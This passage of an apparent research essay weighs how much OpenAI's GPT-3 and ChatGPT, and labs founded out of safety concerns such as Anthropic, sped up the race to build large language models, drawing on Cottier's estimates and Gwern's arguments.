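| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | Not disclosed | Announced May 2021, described in detail January 2022 |
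| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | Not disclosed | March 2022 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Late 2021 (estimate) | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | About January 2022 | May 2022 |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | 176 billion | July 2022 | July 2022 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, China | 130 billion | July 2022 | August 2022 |

How long rivals took to match GPT-3 therefore depends on which event is counted. DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. The public first heard of a comparable model after a year, and Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, came after 23 months. Size is also only a rough guide to quality. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* warned that the larger models were not necessarily better than GPT-3.

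Cottier found that the obstacles differed between labs. Smaller groups lacked chips and experienced engineers. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to copy GPT-3 but never got enough computing power. Google and DeepMind had the chips, data and engineers, but had not realised how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. This supports Gwern's main claim, although Cottier drew partly on the same public record.

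Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another lab would have needed six months to discover a comparable model or the laws behind it. His 90% range was one to 18 months. He said that much of his data was highly uncertain and that many of his conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

He also asked when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, had they not known it was coming. In Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, he combined three estimates:

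| Method | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually expensive models | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| The opinion of one researcher at a safety lab | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier gave a range of 5 to 17 months, but the three estimates vary more than that. He gave half the weight to a method by which GPT-3 was barely early. He sensibly favored it over the average trend because that trend describes typical models, and GPT-3 was the most expensive model of its day. But anyone who preferred the average trend would conclude that OpenAI was two years ahead.

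### Why the gap to the next lab understates the effect

A gap of seven months would measure the leader's effect only if the next lab had worked without its help. Because followers usually copy, the real delay is longer:

Delay without the pioneer = observed gap + time the follower saved by copying

Simply learning that something works can save a lot of time. Gwern quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way toward that answer". If that were literally true, the delay without a pioneer would be twice the observed gap between the pioneer and its followers.

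Other labs learned more than that from GPT-3. OpenAI published its training settings, which Cottier thought would save an imitator about 8% of the compute. Several developers, including Meta and AI21 Labs, built on Megatron-LM, free Nvidia software that began as an adaptation of OpenAI's earlier GPT-2. Interest in GPT-3 surged only after people with access to OpenAI's paid API showed on Twitter what the model could do, so selling access also advertised the approach to OpenAI's competitors.

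With several followers, the lab that came second in reality might not have come first if the pioneer had never existed. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| Lab | Months behind the pioneer | Months saved by copying | Months behind if there had been no pioneer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Lab B comes second because it imitates quickly, while lab C has been working on the idea independently and hardly needs the pioneer. Without the pioneer, lab C would have got there first, 18 months later. That delay is longer than the observed gap of 12 months but shorter than the 24 months lab B would have needed on its own. Labs B and D could then have copied lab C and arrived sooner than the times in the table.

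Cottier guessed that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up work on language models at both DeepMind and Google by six months. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper, so on that estimate it would otherwise have taken about 13 months, finishing in mid-2021. Google would have taken about two years. Cottier also estimated that it would have taken six months for someone else to make the discovery, but this looks too short, because DeepMind needed seven months even with OpenAI's example to follow.

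A weakness of the calculation is that Cottier could not tell whether DeepMind had reacted to the paper, to the later publicity or to inside knowledge. Geoffrey Irving, last author on the Gopher paper, had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. If his team was acting partly on what people had learned at OpenAI, then some of what DeepMind saved came from that knowledge rather than from the published papers.

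### Evidence that others would have got there anyway

Language models were already growing quickly before GPT-3. The largest published model that used all its parameters for every input went from GPT-2's 1.5 billion in February 2019 to 17 billion a year later, with Microsoft's Turing-NLG. At that rate, someone would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did. But the trend partly reflects how fast other companies were following GPT-2. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model, for example, was an enlarged version of it.

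Google's Meena chatbot is better evidence of convergence. According to the compute figures that Cottier used, Google's researchers trained it with 1.1 × 10^23 operations, more than a third of GPT-3's total. They described it four months before OpenAI described GPT-3. Google was therefore willing to use compute almost as freely as OpenAI on one language model, though Meena was a small model of a narrower kind, trained mainly on conversations.

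Falling costs would also have brought the technology within reach of more groups. Cottier estimated that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 cost $12 million, and that Meta's copy two years later cost $1.7 million. Most of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips. In March 2022 DeepMind's researchers published better rules for dividing compute between a model's size and its data. Using them would have cut the cost by another two-thirds, to about $600,000. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had also found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in image recognition had halved every 16 months since 2012, according to the summary in Gwern's *‘AI economics’ directory*.

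These costs cover only successful runs. Cottier put OpenAI's total spending on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failures, at $49 million, with a range of $15 million to $130 million. The central estimate is more than a third of all the donations the nonprofit says it received, so a purely donor-funded OpenAI would have found GPT-3 much harder to afford than the price of the final run suggests.

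Cheaper computing makes it very likely that someone would eventually have trained such a model, but it does not determine in which country, or whether in 2021 or 2023.

Leads have also become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed clearly ahead of its rivals for about a year after March 2023. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, Google released a similar model within three months and DeepSeek within four. Open models have also narrowed the gap. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best ones were about a year behind the best closed models, and in 2026 it put the lag at about four months.

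Short lags show that a lab that stops releasing models will soon lose its lead. They are weaker evidence that the leader makes no difference, because followers can now copy much faster. Followers have more money than in 2020, watch each other closely, and can train their own models on a leader's published answers. A follower that catches up in four months might have taken much longer if nobody had gone first.

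### Was scale a choice?

In *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao argues that the company chose to pursue AI through ever more data and computing power, and that its success led the rest of the industry to accept this as the only way. Her examples of other approaches include the Māori-language speech recognition that Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built from recordings that speakers had agreed to share.

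Hao is right that useful AI does not always need enormous models. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system that did not build on GPT-3, changed biology. DeepMind's Chinchilla also showed that labs had been scaling wastefully. It had 70 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher, which was four times larger and had used about the same compute. Cottier estimated that a model with only 15 billion parameters could have matched GPT-3 if trained on enough text.

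Developers had meanwhile spent nearly two years building models as large as GPT-3 or larger. This looks like a small case of the path dependence that Arthur described, since they followed OpenAI's method before anyone had checked whether it was the best one. The pattern did not last, because a lab that found a cheaper method had a strong incentive to use it.

The Chinchilla result also weakens Hao's broader claim. DeepMind's researchers found a more efficient way to use compute, and labs responded by training better models with as much compute as they could get. DeepSeek likewise learned to use scarce chips efficiently and still wanted more of them. Once scaling laws were public, scale became hard to avoid for a company trying to build the most capable general model. OpenAI's choice probably affected when that happened. It also affected how much money and talent went into general models instead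 of specialised ones, which is closer to Hao's main concern.

### Did ChatGPT start the race?

The race to build AI models was under way before ChatGPT came out. Every model in the table above had come out by then, and Google and Meta had already been buying chips for larger ones. People who say that ChatGPT started the AI race may mean this race or a race to release models.

The claim is much stronger for releases. In May 2022 Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, predicted that the biggest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. He compared ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, and thought nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen its popularity.

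Similar products released shortly before ChatGPT had far less effect. Character.AI, which two former Google chatbot researchers had founded, opened its service to the public in September 2022 without causing a panic at Google. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. The technology alone therefore did not determine how the public reacted. Price, design and luck all seem to have contributed.

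But Gwern suggested that GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3 might have had the same effect as ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, and Claude 3 came out a year after that. If GPT-4 would have started the race anyway, the decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022 brought it forward by only a few months.

People debating this online have guessed that OpenAI brought such products forward by between six months and seven years. They disagree partly because they are imagining different changes. If OpenAI had only skipped one release, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude would still have existed, so six months is reasonable. If it had done none of its language-model work since GPT-2, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic would also have lacked the example they followed. That could easily have added a year or two to the delay, though seven years seems too long given what Google had already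 spent on Meena.

ChatGPT also changed what some researchers worked on. In 2022 DeepMind had described Gato, a single model that could play video games, caption pictures and control a robot arm. Gwern wrote that this line of research ended when Pichai merged Google's labs and had them concentrate on Gemini, a competitor to ChatGPT. He expected Gato's successors to become general-purpose agents, and did not see comparable work again until about 2025. If he is right, ChatGPT sped up work on chatbots and delayed another approach that might have mattered as much. But he was judging Google from outside, and DeepMind might have dropped Gato for other reasons.

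### Did people who feared AI speed it up?

Critics of the AI safety movement argue that it helped create the race it feared. Distrust of Google helped produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI's leaders helped produce Anthropic, so each attempt to build a safer lab added a competitor. Donors with similar fears provided some of the labs' early funding.

Safety research also gave labs a reason to build larger language models. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind's Gopher team had started scaling up its models before GPT-3 because it wanted them for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Anthropic's future founders helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI.

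Much of the underlying technology came from people with other aims. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all thirteen models in the table, while working on translation. Nvidia developed its graphics chips for video games. The ideas were widely known by 2018, and several large companies had commercial reasons to pursue them. The people who feared AI probably changed the timing of its development by a year or two at most, but they had a much larger effect on which companies led.

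Defenders of the safety-minded founders reply that a later start could have been more dangerous. If the price of compute halved every two years, for example, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2022 would cost $25 million in 2026. If no one had scaled up in the meantime, many more companies could have afforded to start at once, and the richest could have jumped several generations of models in a year. They would have had less time to study each generation and fewer employees who expected the models to be dangerous.

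This reply depends on prices falling at the same rate without the AI boom. But AI labs became some of the chip industry's most important customers, and their spending paid for better chips and more factories. With less demand, prices would probably have fallen more slowly and the later race would have been less sudden. Other companies would not necessarily have ignored every risk, either. Google held back Meena and LaMDA, though that kind of commercial caution protects better against offensive or false answers than against catastrophes.

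The two sides also disagree about what limits progress. If the price of compute determines when AGI becomes possible, OpenAI's early models did little to bring it closer, and they gave researchers real systems to study sooner. If new ideas determine the date, finding one a year early brings later advances forward by up to a year. GPT-3 is evidence for both views, because OpenAI needed both a large computer and the confidence to use it on one model. Early success also attracted investment, which paid for compute that would otherwise have arrived later.

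### Did Anthropic raise safety standards?

Anthropic's supporters argue that a lab at the frontier can show its competitors that safety measures are commercially viable. The best example is the safety framework. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

The order of publication is consistent with Anthropic leading and other labs copying it, but those labs also had other reasons to act. The nonprofit now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had been promoting this kind of policy. The British government asked the labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a second summit in Seoul the following May. Anthropic probably influenced the form of these documents and made them appear sooner. Without Anthropic, governments would probably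 still have got similar documents, perhaps a year later and with less detail.

Competitors can also copy a weaker standard, as they may have done in weakening their own promises to pause. Amodei had more success with his promise to admit outside evaluators, which Altman quickly matched. Anthropic seems to have the most influence over measures that cost little and do not slow a lab down.

However, Anthropic made the race more intense. OpenAI seems to have released ChatGPT sooner because of rumours about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot, and by 2026 the two companies were competing for the same customers, researchers and chips. But Anthropic added less to the industry's total spending than it spent itself, because Amazon and Google could have rented many of the chips it used to other companies or trained larger models of their own.

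If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, it would have kept more of the people most worried about safety, and Altman would have faced stronger opposition inside the company when the board dismissed him in 2023. They might equally have lost that argument, as Leike and Sutskever later did, while their work went into OpenAI's products. By leaving, they gave up most of their influence over OpenAI and gained control of another leading lab, which could set an example for its rivals but could not make them follow it.
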